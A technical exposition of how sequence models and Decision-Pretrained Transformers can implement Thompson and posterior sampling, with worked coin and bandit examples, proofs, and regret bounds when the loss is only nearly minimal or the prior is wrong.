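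The idea goes back to Ortega and Braun's *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009). Their Bayesian control rule keeps a posterior over possible worlds, updates it using only the observations that follow each action, and averages the experts' action probabilities under that posterior. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) summarises the aim as predicting observations given actions, instead of predicting both.

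An agent can follow the rule by drawing one world from the posterior and doing what the expert would do in that world. This is Thompson sampling if the expert always plays the best arm, but the agent also copies any mistakes the expert makes. In the five-arm experiment, an agent that has fully identified the best arm will still play another one 40% of the time. Even so, in all three runs that treated actions as interventions, the agent was playing mostly the best arm by the last five rounds.

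The rule doesn't make the agent optimal. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) describes a problem in which an optimal controller learns what it needs in k steps, while the rule takes exponentially longer because it keeps switching at random between two actions. The paper suggests following the same sampled expert for several steps in a row.

A sequence model can learn the intervened probabilities if the training procedure changes. In counterfactual teaching, as Ortega and colleagues call it, the agent acts during training, and an expert who knows which world the agent is in states what the right action would have been. The agent is trained to predict the expert's answer, but its own action goes into the history. In the two-world example, the agent begins with arm 1 equally often in both worlds, and fails 40% of the time in world 1 and 60%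 of the time in world 2. So 40% of the histories that begin with a failure on arm 1 come from world 1, where the expert's answer is arm 1. The exact minimiser therefore predicts arm 1 with probability 0.4, as Thompson sampling requires. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards, can avoid the problem similarly, by using the best action as a label and not as part of the history.

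This kind of training needs an expert who can answer questions about situations the agent has created. Recorded demonstrations generally aren't enough. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the log, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another log that contains the agent's action doesn't help, because that log may come from a different world. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the logs contained every possible sequence.

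For example, the two-world logs would look exactly the same if the worse arm succeeded with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, in which case Thompson sampling would play arm 1 with probability 4/13, or about 0.31, after one failure. They would also look the same if both arms always succeeded with probability 0.6 and each expert had a favourite arm. Repeating the first arm forever would then lose no expected reward. Any loss calculated from these logs is the same in all three cases, so the designer has to add an assumption about what the expert knew. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem how to build such assumptions into this kind of training.

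Some methods try to improve on the logged behaviour by conditioning the model on a goal, such as a high reward, and taking the action it predicts. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky arm gives 1 in a lucky world, which has probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Even if the logger chose between the arms at random, every reward of 1 in the logs came from the risky arm. An agent that conditions on a reward of 1 will therefore always play the risky arm, for an average reward of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on it gives false information about the world. Cai and colleagues cite later papers by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), Malenica and Murphy (2023) and Russo (2026), which prove that conditioning on goals can fail when rewards are noisy.

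Conditioning on actions does no harm if the model's input already contains everything the expert knew. If the prior information identifies the world, the expert's choice adds no information about it. The harm can also be small when the outcomes are very informative. If the five arms had success rates of 0.99 and 0.01, a failure would divide an arm's odds by 99, far outweighing the factor of 6 from having played it, so the agent would soon abandon a bad arm.

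## Predicting the best action instead of the outcomes

An agent that generates outcome tables uses them only to find which arm does best in them, so a model could skip the tables and predict the best arm directly from the history. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) from the previous section to do this. They proved that sampling from an ideal model's prediction is exact posterior sampling, which in a bandit problem is Thompson sampling.

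### Training data and loss

To make a training example, the trainer draws a task from the task distribution, records a history of actions and rewards in that task, and labels the history with the task's best action. The model's input is only the history. In the bandit experiments of Lee and colleagues, each task had five arms, with mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and normally distributed noise added to each reward. The label was the arm with the highest mean, which the trainer could look up because it had drawn the means.

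Let $D_j$ be the first j interactions in a history of length n, and $a^*$ the label. The loss of a model M is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{j=0}^{n} \log M(a^* \mid D_j)\right].$$

An agent that starts without data needs the term for j = 0, because otherwise the loss wouldn't determine its first choice.

Now fix a history h, and let q(a) be the probability that the label is a, given h. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log M(a^* \mid h) \mid h\right] = \text{entropy}(q) + D\big(q \,\|\, M(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

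$$\text{which is lowest only when } M(a \mid h) = q(a) = \mathbb{P}(A^* = a \mid h) \text{ for every } a.$$

An agent that samples its action from M therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one.

The choice of label determines which definition of "best" the agent uses. For the coin, suppose the trainer labels a history "A" if θ is above 1/2 and "B" otherwise. After one success, 3/4 of the examples have the label "A", so the exact minimiser of this loss outputs 3/4. If the trainer instead generates all three tosses and labels the arm with the higher row average, the output is 5/6.

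Sampling the label once is enough, unlike sampling a single reward, because the label is a fixed fact about the task. After thousands of tosses of a coin with a rate of 0.6, the label "A" is almost certain.

The agent has to sample its actions, because always taking the most probable one would break the probability matching. Lee and colleagues took the most probable action when the model had to choose from a fixed dataset, but sampled when the agent gathered its own data. Over 500 steps, the sampling agent's regret matched that of Thompson sampling. But the version of Thompson sampling they compared it with assumed normally distributed means, so it wasn't exact for these tasks either.

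### The equivalence theorem

Lee and colleagues' theorem also covers Markov decision processes, in which an action can move the agent to a new state, such as another square in a maze. The agent acts in episodes of H steps. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to these problems. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a whole task from its posterior and follows that task's best policy until the episode ends.

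The theorem assumes the following:

- Posterior sampling uses the training distribution over tasks as its prior.
- The training data cover enough cases for all the required conditional probabilities to be well defined.
- After every possible input, the model's output equals the label's conditional probability in the training distribution.
- The training histories are compliant, meaning that each recorded action depends only on the current state and the earlier data, and not on the hidden task.
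- The model's input also includes the states and actions so far in the current episode. In training, the trainer draws such a sequence of states without regard to the task and labels each state with the task's best action.

Let D be the data from earlier episodes, τ the actual task, and ξ a sequence of states and actions for the next episode. The theorem states that

$$P_{M}(\xi \mid D, \tau) = P_{\text{posterior sampling}}(\xi \mid D, \tau) \quad \text{for every } \xi.$$

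To support the assumption about the model's output, Lee and colleagues cite a standard result for a finite class of F models that contains the true conditional distribution. With N independent training examples, the fitted model's squared error is at most 8 log(F/δ)/N with probability at least 1 − δ. This error is averaged over the training inputs, but the theorem requires the output to be right after every input.

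### The proof and the need for compliant histories

The proof starts by showing that a history implies the same distribution over tasks in the training data as it does for posterior sampling. For a bandit history with actions $a_j$ and rewards $r_j$, the training data give

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau) \prod_j P(r_j \mid a_j, \tau)\, P(a_j \mid D_{j-1}, \tau).$$

This step requires compliance, which removes τ from the last factor. That factor is then the same for every task and cancels, leaving the ordinary posterior. The earlier proof for outcome tables used the same cancellation, but applied it to the agent's own choices instead of the choices of whoever collected the training histories.

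Even with correct labels, a model can learn the wrong action probabilities if the histories are non-compliant. In the two-world example, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the histories come from the expert who always plays the better arm. Every history in which arm 1 failed then comes from world 1, so its label is always arm 1. The exact minimiser therefore gives arm 1 probability 1, where Thompson sampling requires 0.4. This is self-delusion again, and histories from a collector that picks arms at random would avoid it, giving the correct 0.4.

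Lee and colleagues also prove that any two compliant collectors give the same exact minimiser if both can produce the same histories. A collector that picks actions at random is then as good as one that uses Thompson sampling.

Non-compliant histories can be useful. The researchers trained another model on histories in which the best arm appeared more often than chance would explain, so an arm's popularity was evidence that it was good. The model did better than the standard DPT on new datasets with the same bias. But its inferences would be wrong on data that an agent had collected by itself, because the agent's choices contain no such evidence.

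The rest of the proof is an induction over the steps of an episode. The first state comes from the actual task under both methods. Posterior sampling takes the best action for a task drawn from the posterior, and the model outputs the distribution of that action, so the first action also has the same distribution under both methods. This completes the proof for bandit problems, where an episode is one step.

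Suppose the two methods agree up to step h − 1. The next state again comes from the actual task, so only the next action remains. Posterior sampling drew its task before the episode began. Given the actions since then, the probability that it drew τ is proportional to

$$P(\tau \mid D) \prod_{i<h} \pi^*_\tau(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the best policy for τ. The probabilities of moving between states depend on the actual task and not on the drawn one, so they cancel. The training data give exactly the same expression, because the trainer labelled each earlier state in the episode with τ's best action. Averaging the best action in the current state over these weights gives both methods the same next action in distribution.

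### One task per episode

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right of the starting point, and an episode lasts ten steps. An agent using posterior sampling picks a side and walks all the way there. That one episode reveals where the reward is, whether or not the agent reached it.

A model without a record of the current episode would choose left or right with equal probability at every step. It would reach an end in only one episode in 512 and learn nothing from the others. With the record, after the agent steps left, the model's input includes "left" as the best action in the starting state. Every training example with that record has the label "left", so the agent keeps going left.

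The model treats its own actions as evidence about the task, but only until the episode ends. This reproduces posterior sampling, which keeps the same sampled task for the whole episode, whatever happens. Afterwards, the actions and rewards join the data from earlier episodes, where the actions no longer count as evidence about the task.

Lee and colleagues left this record out of their experiments and called the simpler version a convenient approximation. One experiment used a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal and episodes of 100 steps. Given a dataset of random moves with an average total reward of 1.1, the model earned 61.5 on goals that were not used in training. This good performance doesn't follow from the theorem, because the model had no record of the episode and took the most probable action at each step.

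### Regret bounds that carry over

Since the ideal model and posterior sampling behave identically, known regret bounds for posterior sampling also apply to the model. Lee and colleagues give two such bounds, both in Õ notation, which omits constants and logarithmic factors.

For decision processes with S states, |𝒜| actions and K episodes of H steps, with expected rewards between 0 and 1 and training data from uniformly sampled states and actions, the expected total regret is at most

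$$\tilde{O}\left(C H^{3/2} S \sqrt{|\mathcal{A}| K}\right).$$

Here no task is more than C times as likely at test time as in training. If a kind of task makes up 1% of the training distribution and all of the test distribution, C is at least 100.

The other bound is for linear bandits, where each arm has d known or unknown features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights that differ between tasks. The arms' features stay the same across tasks, the weights and the reward noise are normally distributed, and the test tasks come from the training distribution. Over K steps, the expected regret is at most

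$$\tilde{O}\left(d \sqrt{K}\right).$$

This holds even if the training histories come from a Thompson sampler that treats the arms as unrelated, for which the bound is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}| K})$. With 10,000 arms and ten features, the factor in front of $\sqrt{K}$ is 10 for the model and 100 for the sampler. The model can do better than the algorithm that collected its data because the labels come from the real tasks and the exact posterior reflects everything the arms have in common.

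The same is true of the earlier pair of arms with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. After one success on arm 1, the exact minimiser of the DPT loss gives the correct 0.9 rather than the 0.70 from separate outcome models, because its input and labels cover both arms. In an experiment with ten arms and two features, a DPT did much better than the Thompson sampler that produced its training histories, and nearly as well as an algorithm that knew the features.

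Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead labels each history with the next action of the learning algorithm that produced it. A model that exactly minimises this loss copies that algorithm, so it treats the arms as unrelated if the algorithm does, and it is a Thompson sampler only if the algorithm is one.

### When the model only approximates the posterior

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) puts the two training methods into one framework and bounds the effect of learning from finite data. A collector produces n histories of T steps, and an expert, who may know the hidden task, labels each step with an action. The model learns the expert's average behaviour given the history, which is Thompson sampling if the expert always names the best action.

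For DPT, their bound on the difference in expected total reward between the trained model and Thompson sampling is

$$c\,T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N} T / \delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for rewards between −1 and 1, and c is an unspecified constant. The number 𝒩 measures the size of the model class by counting the algorithms needed to approximate every algorithm in it. The realisability term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how far the best model in the class is from Thompson sampling, and is zero if the class contains Thompson sampling. One factor of T comes from adding up the errors at T steps, and the other arises because a single changed action can affect the reward of the whole run.

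The distribution ratio ℛ compares the imitated algorithm with the collector:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{Thompson sampling}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{Thompson sampling}}(A_t \mid H_{t-1})}{\mathbb{P}_{\text{collector}}(A_t \mid H_{t-1})}\right].$$

Training measures the model's error on the collector's histories, but the agent will produce histories like those of a Thompson sampler. Suppose the collector picks uniformly among five arms, one of which is so clearly the best that Thompson sampling soon plays it at almost every step. Each of those steps multiplies the ratio of the history's probability under Thompson sampling to its probability under the collector by nearly 5, and after 100 of them the ratio is about 8 × 10⁶⁹. A history with the same arm 100 times in a row practically never appears in the training data, so the model can have a small average error on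 that data and still be badly wrong after such a history.

For an exact minimiser, the ratio wouldn't matter as long as every such history was possible. For an approximate one, the trainer can limit the ratio by including some runs of Thompson sampling. If these runs make up a fraction α of the histories, ℛ is at most 1/α, but the trainer needs a Thompson sampler to produce them.

Lin and colleagues tested this on five-armed bandits with 200 steps and 100,000 training histories, mixing random play and Thompson sampling in different proportions. A larger share of random play led to more regret. When trained only on random histories, the transformer still imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 steps, which is better than the theory predicts.

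The bound is too loose to explain any of these results. Even with c and ℛ equal to 1, no realisability error and a class of one model, it comes to about 364 for δ = 0.05. With rewards of 0 or 1, no agent's regret could exceed 200 over 200 steps. The transformer trained on equal numbers of random and Thompson sampling histories nevertheless had about the same regret as Thompson sampling.

Lin and colleagues also consider a trainer who doesn't know the best action and has to estimate it from a complete recorded history. The bound then gains a term for the KL divergence from the distribution of the estimated labels to the posterior over best actions. The ideal label is therefore a sample from that posterior rather than the most likely action. Suppose the record contains one toss of A, which succeeded. If the trainer always labels A as best, the model will output 1. To get the correct 3/4, the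 trainer has to label A as best only three quarters of the time. The two kinds of label become more alike as the recorded histories get longer and leave less doubt about the best action.

### How the two routes compare

The table sets DPT beside the outcome-predicting method of Cai and colleagues.

| | Predicting outcomes | Predicting the best action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Complete sequences of outcomes for each arm | Compliant histories, each with the task's best action |
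| Computation per decision | One prediction for each missing outcome | One prediction |
| What the agent can sample | Outcomes, and anything it can calculate from them | Actions only |
| Guarantee for a perfect model | The whole table is an exact posterior sample | The action is an exact posterior sample |
| Guarantee for an imperfect model | A regret bound that depends on the excess loss | A bound that also depends on the distribution ratio |

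Best-action labels are easy to get in a simulator, where the trainer sets the success rates. They are harder to get from real records, but a trainer with complete outcome tables can calculate the best arm for each table and could use either method. Lee and colleagues also tried labels from agents that had learned each training task by ordinary reinforcement learning, and performance dropped only slightly.

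DPT needs much less computation. With ten arms and 500 steps, an agent that fills in the whole table has to generate 5,000 outcomes before its first choice, while DPT runs the network once.

However, a DPT predicts the best action only for the decision problem it was trained on. Suppose arm B's guaranteed reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7. An agent with an outcome model can generate tosses for A as before and compare their average with 0.7. A DPT trained on the old labels still plays A with probability 3/4 after one success, although the probability that θ exceeds 0.7 is only 0.51, so it has to be retrained on new labels.

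*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output to the network so that it can generate rewards, which one of the paper's statistical tests of trained DPTs requires. One variant predicts the best action together with its reward. That reward can't be used to fill in an outcome table, because after one success A's chance of another is 2/3 overall but 7/9 among the tasks in which A is the best arm. The other variant predicts the next action and reward in histories from an expert such as a Thompson sampler. Like algorithm distillation, it needs a good source algorithm but no best-action labels.

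### Variants that change the assumptions

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rewards in the history with preferences between pairs of actions. One of its models keeps the best-action labels. The argument for exactness still works for this model, because it requires that the collector's choices not depend on the hidden task but doesn't require the history to contain rewards. The exact minimiser therefore outputs the posterior over best actions given the preferences.

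However, comparisons may be less informative than rewards. In the two-world example, people would prefer the better arm about 55% of the time under the preference model from Dong and colleagues' experiments, applied to the arms' success rates. The exact minimiser would then play arm 1 with probability 0.55 after one comparison in its favour, compared with 0.6 after one observed success on that arm.

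Another of their methods also drops the labels. Its loss rewards the model for giving the preferred action a higher probability than the rejected one, so the exactness argument no longer applies. Suppose the model has already identified the task, and the trainer scores it on new comparisons between the two arms. The simplest version of the loss, with both weights set to 1, would be lowest when the model gives the better arm a probability of 0.55, the rate at which people prefer it, whereas Thompson sampling would play that arm every time.

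A method that loses the equivalence does not necessarily earn less reward. With step-by-step preferences, the method without labels consistently outperformed DPT on a simulated robot task, even though DPT had both rewards and best-action labels. On the grid with the hidden goal, DPT did best overall.

The assumption that the model's output can represent the whole posterior over best actions may fail when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint. If the best move is equally likely to be hard left or hard right, a network that outputs a single average will go straight ahead, which is never the best move. *Vintix II* (2026) combines DPT training with a flow-based generative output, which turns random noise into sampled actions and can represent both possibilities.

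## How much survives when the loss is only nearly minimal

Training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so the result about exact minimisers rarely applies directly. For an agent that generates outcome tables, Cai and colleagues proved that a small excess loss has a limited effect on both the tables and the agent's reward. They make the same assumptions as before about the data and how the agent uses the model, but no longer assume that the loss is minimal. The model can be wrong in any way, and its predictions don't have to be exchangeable or follow from a prior.

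### A slightly wrong coin model

Suppose the three-step coin's success rate is uniformly distributed, as before, but the model's predictions come from a Beta(2, 2) prior, which favours rates near 1/2. After s successes in n tosses, the model's probability of success on the next toss is (s + 2)/(n + 4), which is what the uniform prior would give after one more success and one more failure.

Both priors give the first toss a 1/2 chance of success. The models differ on what follows. After one success, the four possible completions have these probabilities:

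| Tosses 2 and 3 | True probability | Model's probability | Best arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, success | 0.500 | 0.400 | A |
| Success, failure | 0.167 | 0.200 | A |
| Failure, success | 0.167 | 0.200 | A |
| Failure, failure | 0.167 | 0.200 | B |

The agent therefore plays A with probability 0.80, where exact Thompson sampling requires 0.833.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here the event is two successes, and the distance is 0.100. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence from the true completions to the model's is

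$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.5}{0.4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1/6}{0.2} = 0.0204 \text{ nats},$$

so the bound is 0.101, and the actual distance nearly reaches it.

This divergence equals the model's excess loss over the three tosses. The model predicts the first toss correctly, so all of its excess loss comes from the two tosses that the agent still has to generate.

### From the loss to the generated tables

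Let ε be a model's excess loss on one arm's row, averaged over arms. Proposition 2 of Cai and colleagues bounds the error in the generated table $\hat\tau_t$ at any step t:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(\mathbb{P}(\tau \in \cdot \mid H_{t-1}) \,\|\, \mathbb{P}(\hat\tau_t \in \cdot \mid H_{t-1})\big)\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\varepsilon.$$

The expectation is over the histories that arise when the agent acts in the real task, choosing its actions by any rule that uses only its history and independent random numbers. |𝒜|ε is the excess loss summed over all the arms. In the coin problem the model predicts arm B perfectly, so the sum is 0.0204 nats.

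The order of the two distributions matters. The paper's main text reverses them, but its appendix proves the version above, and the reversed version is false in general. For the coin that always lands on the same unknown side, a model that predicts a repeat with probability 0.99 instead of 1 has an excess loss of only 0.0201 nats over three tosses. But the model sometimes generates rows that contain both sides, which can't happen with the real coin, so the divergence from the generated tables to the true ones is infinite.

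The proof puts all |𝒜|T entries of the table in one list, in the order in which the agent observes or generates them. It compares three distributions over such lists. In P, every entry comes from the true conditional distribution. In Q, every entry comes from the model. In M, the first t − 1 entries come from the true distribution and the rest from the model, which is what happens when the agent generates a table at step t. The argument is then a chain of three relations:

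$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(\mathbb{P}(\tau \in \cdot \mid H_{t-1}) \,\|\, \mathbb{P}(\hat\tau_t \in \cdot \mid H_{t-1})\big)\right] \le D(P \,\|\, M) \le D(P \,\|\, Q) = |\mathcal{A}|\,\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, because the completed table is a function of the list, and applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the divergence between them. P and M agree on the first t − 1 entries, so all of the divergence between them comes from the later entries.

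D(P ‖ Q) is the sum of the divergence over the first t − 1 entries and the expected divergence over the rest. M and Q produce the later entries in the same way, so the later part equals D(P ‖ M). The earlier part is never negative, so D(P ‖ Q) is at least D(P ‖ M).

For the final equality, the chain rule splits D(P ‖ Q) into one term for each entry. The rule for choosing the next entry is the same under P and Q, so it contributes nothing. Each remaining term compares the true and predicted distributions of one outcome, given the same arm's earlier outcomes in the list. Because the real outcomes are exchangeable, an arm's outcomes have the same joint distribution in list order as in time order. The terms for one arm therefore sum to that arm's excess loss, by the identity between excess loss and KL divergence.

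The coin example shows that the inequality can be loose. After two real tosses of A, only one entry remains. The model gives the correct probabilities for that entry if the two tosses differed, but if they matched, it gives a third matching toss probability 2/3 instead of the correct 3/4. The expected divergence is 0.0109 nats, about half the bound, because real outcomes have replaced some of the entries on which the model would have made errors.

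The bound does not depend on how closely the agent's behaviour resembles that of whoever collected the training data, because the agent's choices affect only the order in which entries appear in the list. Every row is complete by the end, and under exchangeability the expected error over a complete row is the same in any order. Lin and colleagues' bound for models that predict the best action, by contrast, includes a distribution ratio to account for the mismatch in behaviour.

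The bound also limits how errors accumulate as the model conditions on its own samples. Suppose a row has 500 outcomes and the excess loss is 0.0004 nats per prediction, or 0.2 nats in total. Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of at most 0.316 for the whole row. Applying it to each prediction separately and adding the 500 results would give a bound of 7.07, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1.

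By the data-processing inequality, the same bound holds for anything the agent calculates from the table, including the best arm. Applying Pinsker's inequality and averaging over histories gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathbb{P}(A^* = \cdot \mid H_{t-1}),\, \mathbb{P}(A_t = \cdot \mid H_{t-1})\big)\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,\varepsilon}{2}},$$

where TV is the total variation distance. An agent with a nearly minimal loss is thus approximately a Thompson sampler, in the sense that its choice probabilities are close to the right ones on average. For the coin after one success they differ by 0.033, a third of the 0.101 that the bound allows.

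### From the loss to regret

A sequence model can also serve as a simulator. Whenever an agent plays an arm, the simulator samples the outcome from the model's prediction, given that arm's earlier outcomes. Let $\Delta(\pi; p)$ be the regret per step of a policy π in the real task, and $\Delta(\pi; \hat p)$ its regret in the simulator. Proposition 3 of Cai and colleagues states that for any policy,

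$$\Delta(\pi; p) \le \Delta(\pi; \hat p) + \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

The proof draws all the random quantities before the agent starts. It uses a table with one row per arm, where the kth entry is the outcome the agent gets the kth time it plays that arm. This indexing matters for the simulator because the model's predictions may depend on the order of outcomes, but it makes no difference for the real task, where outcomes are exchangeable.

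The policy's regret in one run is then a fixed function of the prior information, the table and the agent's random numbers. Only the table's distribution differs between the two settings, and the divergence between its two distributions is |𝒜|ε. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root above.

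The proof wrongly assumes that the per-step regret in a single run is between 0 and 1, when it can be negative. Suppose each of two arms gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent plays it and 0 the second time. An agent that plays each arm once gets a total reward of 2, while playing either arm twice gives only 1. The per-step regret still lies between −1 and 1, so allowing for negative values at most doubles the penalty.

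Now let π be the agent that fills in tables with the model. In the simulator, the model's predictions are the true conditional distributions, so the agent is an exact Thompson sampler there. The regret bound for exact Thompson sampling covers any joint distribution over the table, and therefore applies even if the simulated outcomes drift over time. Combining it with Proposition 3 gives Corollary 7:

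$$\Delta(\pi; p) \le \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}| \log |\mathcal{A}|}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

Only the first term falls as the horizon grows. The tighter bound for problems where prior information rules out most arms also carries over, but whether an arm counts as ruled out now depends on the model's probabilities.

For the three-step coin, all the histories can be added up by hand:

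| Coins the agent faces | Model the agent uses | Regret per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform rates | Exact minimiser | 0.141 |
| Uniform rates | Beta(2, 2) rule | 0.143 |
| Beta(2, 2) rates, as simulated | Beta(2, 2) rule | 0.136 |

Under Proposition 3, the real regret can exceed the simulated regret by up to 0.101, but the gap is only 0.007. The wrong prior raises the agent's regret by only 0.002 per step compared with an exact minimiser. The error in the generated tables is close to its bound, but most of it either falls on completions that have the same best arm under either model or changes choices between arms with similar expected rewards.

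### How small the excess loss has to be

The loss is a sum over the whole row, so the requirement on each prediction becomes stricter as rows get longer. With 10 arms and 500 steps, the penalty is the square root of 5ε. It is below 1, the largest possible regret per step, only if ε is below 0.2 nats, or an average of 0.0004 nats per prediction.

A useful guarantee requires much more. The penalty equals the bound for exact Thompson sampling when

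$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log |\mathcal{A}|}{T}.$$

With 10 arms and 500 steps, the permitted excess loss is 0.0046 nats per row, or about 0.000009 nats per prediction. Doubling the number of steps halves the permitted excess per row and quarters it per prediction.

These differences are small compared with the loss itself. For a coin with a uniformly distributed rate, the exact minimiser has a loss of about 253 nats over 500 tosses, so an excess of 0.2 nats is less than a thousandth of the total. Outside synthetic problems, the designer also doesn't know the lowest possible loss, so they can't calculate ε. Comparing two models on held-out data gives the difference between their excess losses. The worse model's excess must be at least that large, but the comparison sets no upper limit on the better model's excess.

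A penalty above 1 doesn't mean that the agent will do badly, because the bound must hold for the most harmful errors that a given excess loss allows. A model that is slightly wrong about every arm can have the same ε as one that is perfect on 999 arms in 1,000 and wrong by 20 nats on the other. Corollary 7 gives both the same guarantee, although an agent using the second model could behave completely wrongly on the rare arms.

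Proposition 2 also averages over histories. If |𝒜|ε is 0.01 nats, then by Markov's inequality the divergence at a given step can reach 1 nat in at most 1% of histories. A designer who cares about those histories, or about one rare kind of task, would have to measure the loss on them separately.

### A wrong prior that data would correct

In the Beta(2, 2) example, the model has the right description of a coin and the wrong prior over its rate. Cai and colleagues give a general bound for this kind of error. Let ν be the true prior for an arm's latent parameter and $\hat\nu$ the model's prior. Then

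$$\varepsilon \le D(\nu \,\|\, \hat\nu).$$

The proof compares the two descriptions as joint distributions over the latent parameter and the sequence of outcomes. They agree on how the parameter produces outcomes, so the divergence between them is the divergence between their priors. Dropping the parameter cannot increase this divergence. If the divergence between the priors is finite, it therefore limits the excess loss from a wrong prior, however long the sequence is.

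For a uniform prior and a Beta(2, 2) model, the limit is 2 − log 6, or 0.208 nats. The excess loss rises towards this limit from 0.0204 nats at three tosses, and the penalty in the coin problem rises from 0.101 to 0.323. But the agent's actual regret per step goes to zero, because a Beta(2, 2) prior leaves every rate between 0 and 1 possible and the agent keeps trying A until it is clear from the data which arm is better. On this problem, the penalty persists only because the bound is loose.

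### A wrong prior that prevents its own correction

Cai and colleagues constructed another example to show that a wrong prior can do lasting harm. Each arm is labeled "safe" or "risky" with equal probability. Safe arms succeed half the time, and the model assigns them that rate. Risky arms are equally likely to have a success rate of 3/4 or 1/4, but the model gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/T².

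Suppose T is 1,000 and the agent faces one arm of each kind. The model gives the risky arm a one-in-a-million chance of having the higher rate. The risky arm's generated row almost never beats the safe arm's unless it is generated at that higher rate, so the agent has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of playing the risky arm at least once in the 1,000 steps. Half of the risky arms are actually good, and on those the agent loses 0.25 per step throughout the run.

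A small amount of data would fix the error. Each success triples the odds of the higher rate, and each failure divides them by three. If the rate is 3/4, about 25 tosses are typically enough to overcome odds of a million to one against it. The agent never makes those tosses, because it chooses which arm to play using the same prior that they would correct. Someone who could watch the risky arm's outcomes without having to play it would soon discover the error.

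Testing the agent in the simulator wouldn't reveal the problem either. In simulated tasks, nearly all risky arms are bad, so an agent that ignores them has little regret there. Proposition 3 still holds, but the difference between simulated and real regret is now large.

An agent could toss every risky arm 25 times regardless of the model's prediction. On a bad arm, it would lose about 0.006 per step over the run, while on a good arm it could prevent a loss of 0.25 per step. The agent would no longer match the model's probabilities, and its regret in the simulator would go up.

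The agent leaves thousands of articles untried because the model predicts they are unpromising. This saves effort when the model is right but is dangerous otherwise.

### What the example proves about the bound

The excess loss in this example is not small. For long rows it is close to its upper limit,

$$\varepsilon \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{T^2}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{T}{2},$$

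where the outer factor of 1/2 is the share of risky arms. At 1,000 steps this comes to 3.1 nats, and the penalty for two arms is 1.76. Since regret per step can't exceed 1, Corollary 7 gives no information about this problem. The example proves that regret can persist over arbitrarily long horizons when the excess loss grows only like log T. It does not prove that regret ever grows like the square root of the excess loss.

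Changing the share of risky arms makes the difference visible. Let each arm be risky with a small probability q. A pair with one safe and one risky arm has probability of about 2q, and the agent loses an average of 1/8 per step on such a pair, so

$$\text{regret from neglected arms} \approx \frac{q}{4}, \qquad \varepsilon \approx q \log\frac{T}{2}.$$

The penalty for two arms is the square root of ε. At 1,000 steps, the figures are:

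| Share of risky arms | Excess loss per row | Penalty in the bound | Regret from neglected arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00062 | 0.025 | 0.000025 |

Making risky arms a hundred times rarer reduces the harm by a factor of 100 but the square-root penalty by a factor of only 10. In this family of problems, regret is proportional to the excess loss, so the square root overstates regret more and more as the excess loss shrinks.

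One can also hold the excess loss ε fixed as the horizon T grows by making risky arms rarer. The regret per step from neglected arms is then about ε/(4 log(T/2)). With ε at 0.1 nats, this is 0.004 at a thousand steps and 0.002 at a million, so a thousandfold increase in the horizon only halves the regret per step.

Cai and colleagues describe the penalty's independence of T as tight in the sense of this example, but they don't claim that the bound is tight in all settings. Zhang and colleagues cite the result as showing that dependence on the square root of ε is unavoidable in general. The safe-and-risky example doesn't support that stronger reading, though some other problem might. The question matters to a designer because a penalty proportional to ε would be far smaller for a well-trained model.

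### Earlier results on wrong priors

Cai and colleagues explain why theorems about Thompson sampling with a wrong prior can appear to disagree. In the standard results, the problem stays fixed as the horizon grows, and regret per step goes to zero under a fixed prior that leaves every possibility open. In other results, the hardest problem can change with the horizon, so the prior can give the truth less and less probability, and the regret from a wrong prior can be very large.

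The safe-and-risky example belongs to the pessimistic kind because the model's probability of 1/T² shrinks as T grows. If that probability stayed at one in a million over a run of a billion steps, the agent would typically need millions of steps to discover a good risky arm, which is still a small part of the run.

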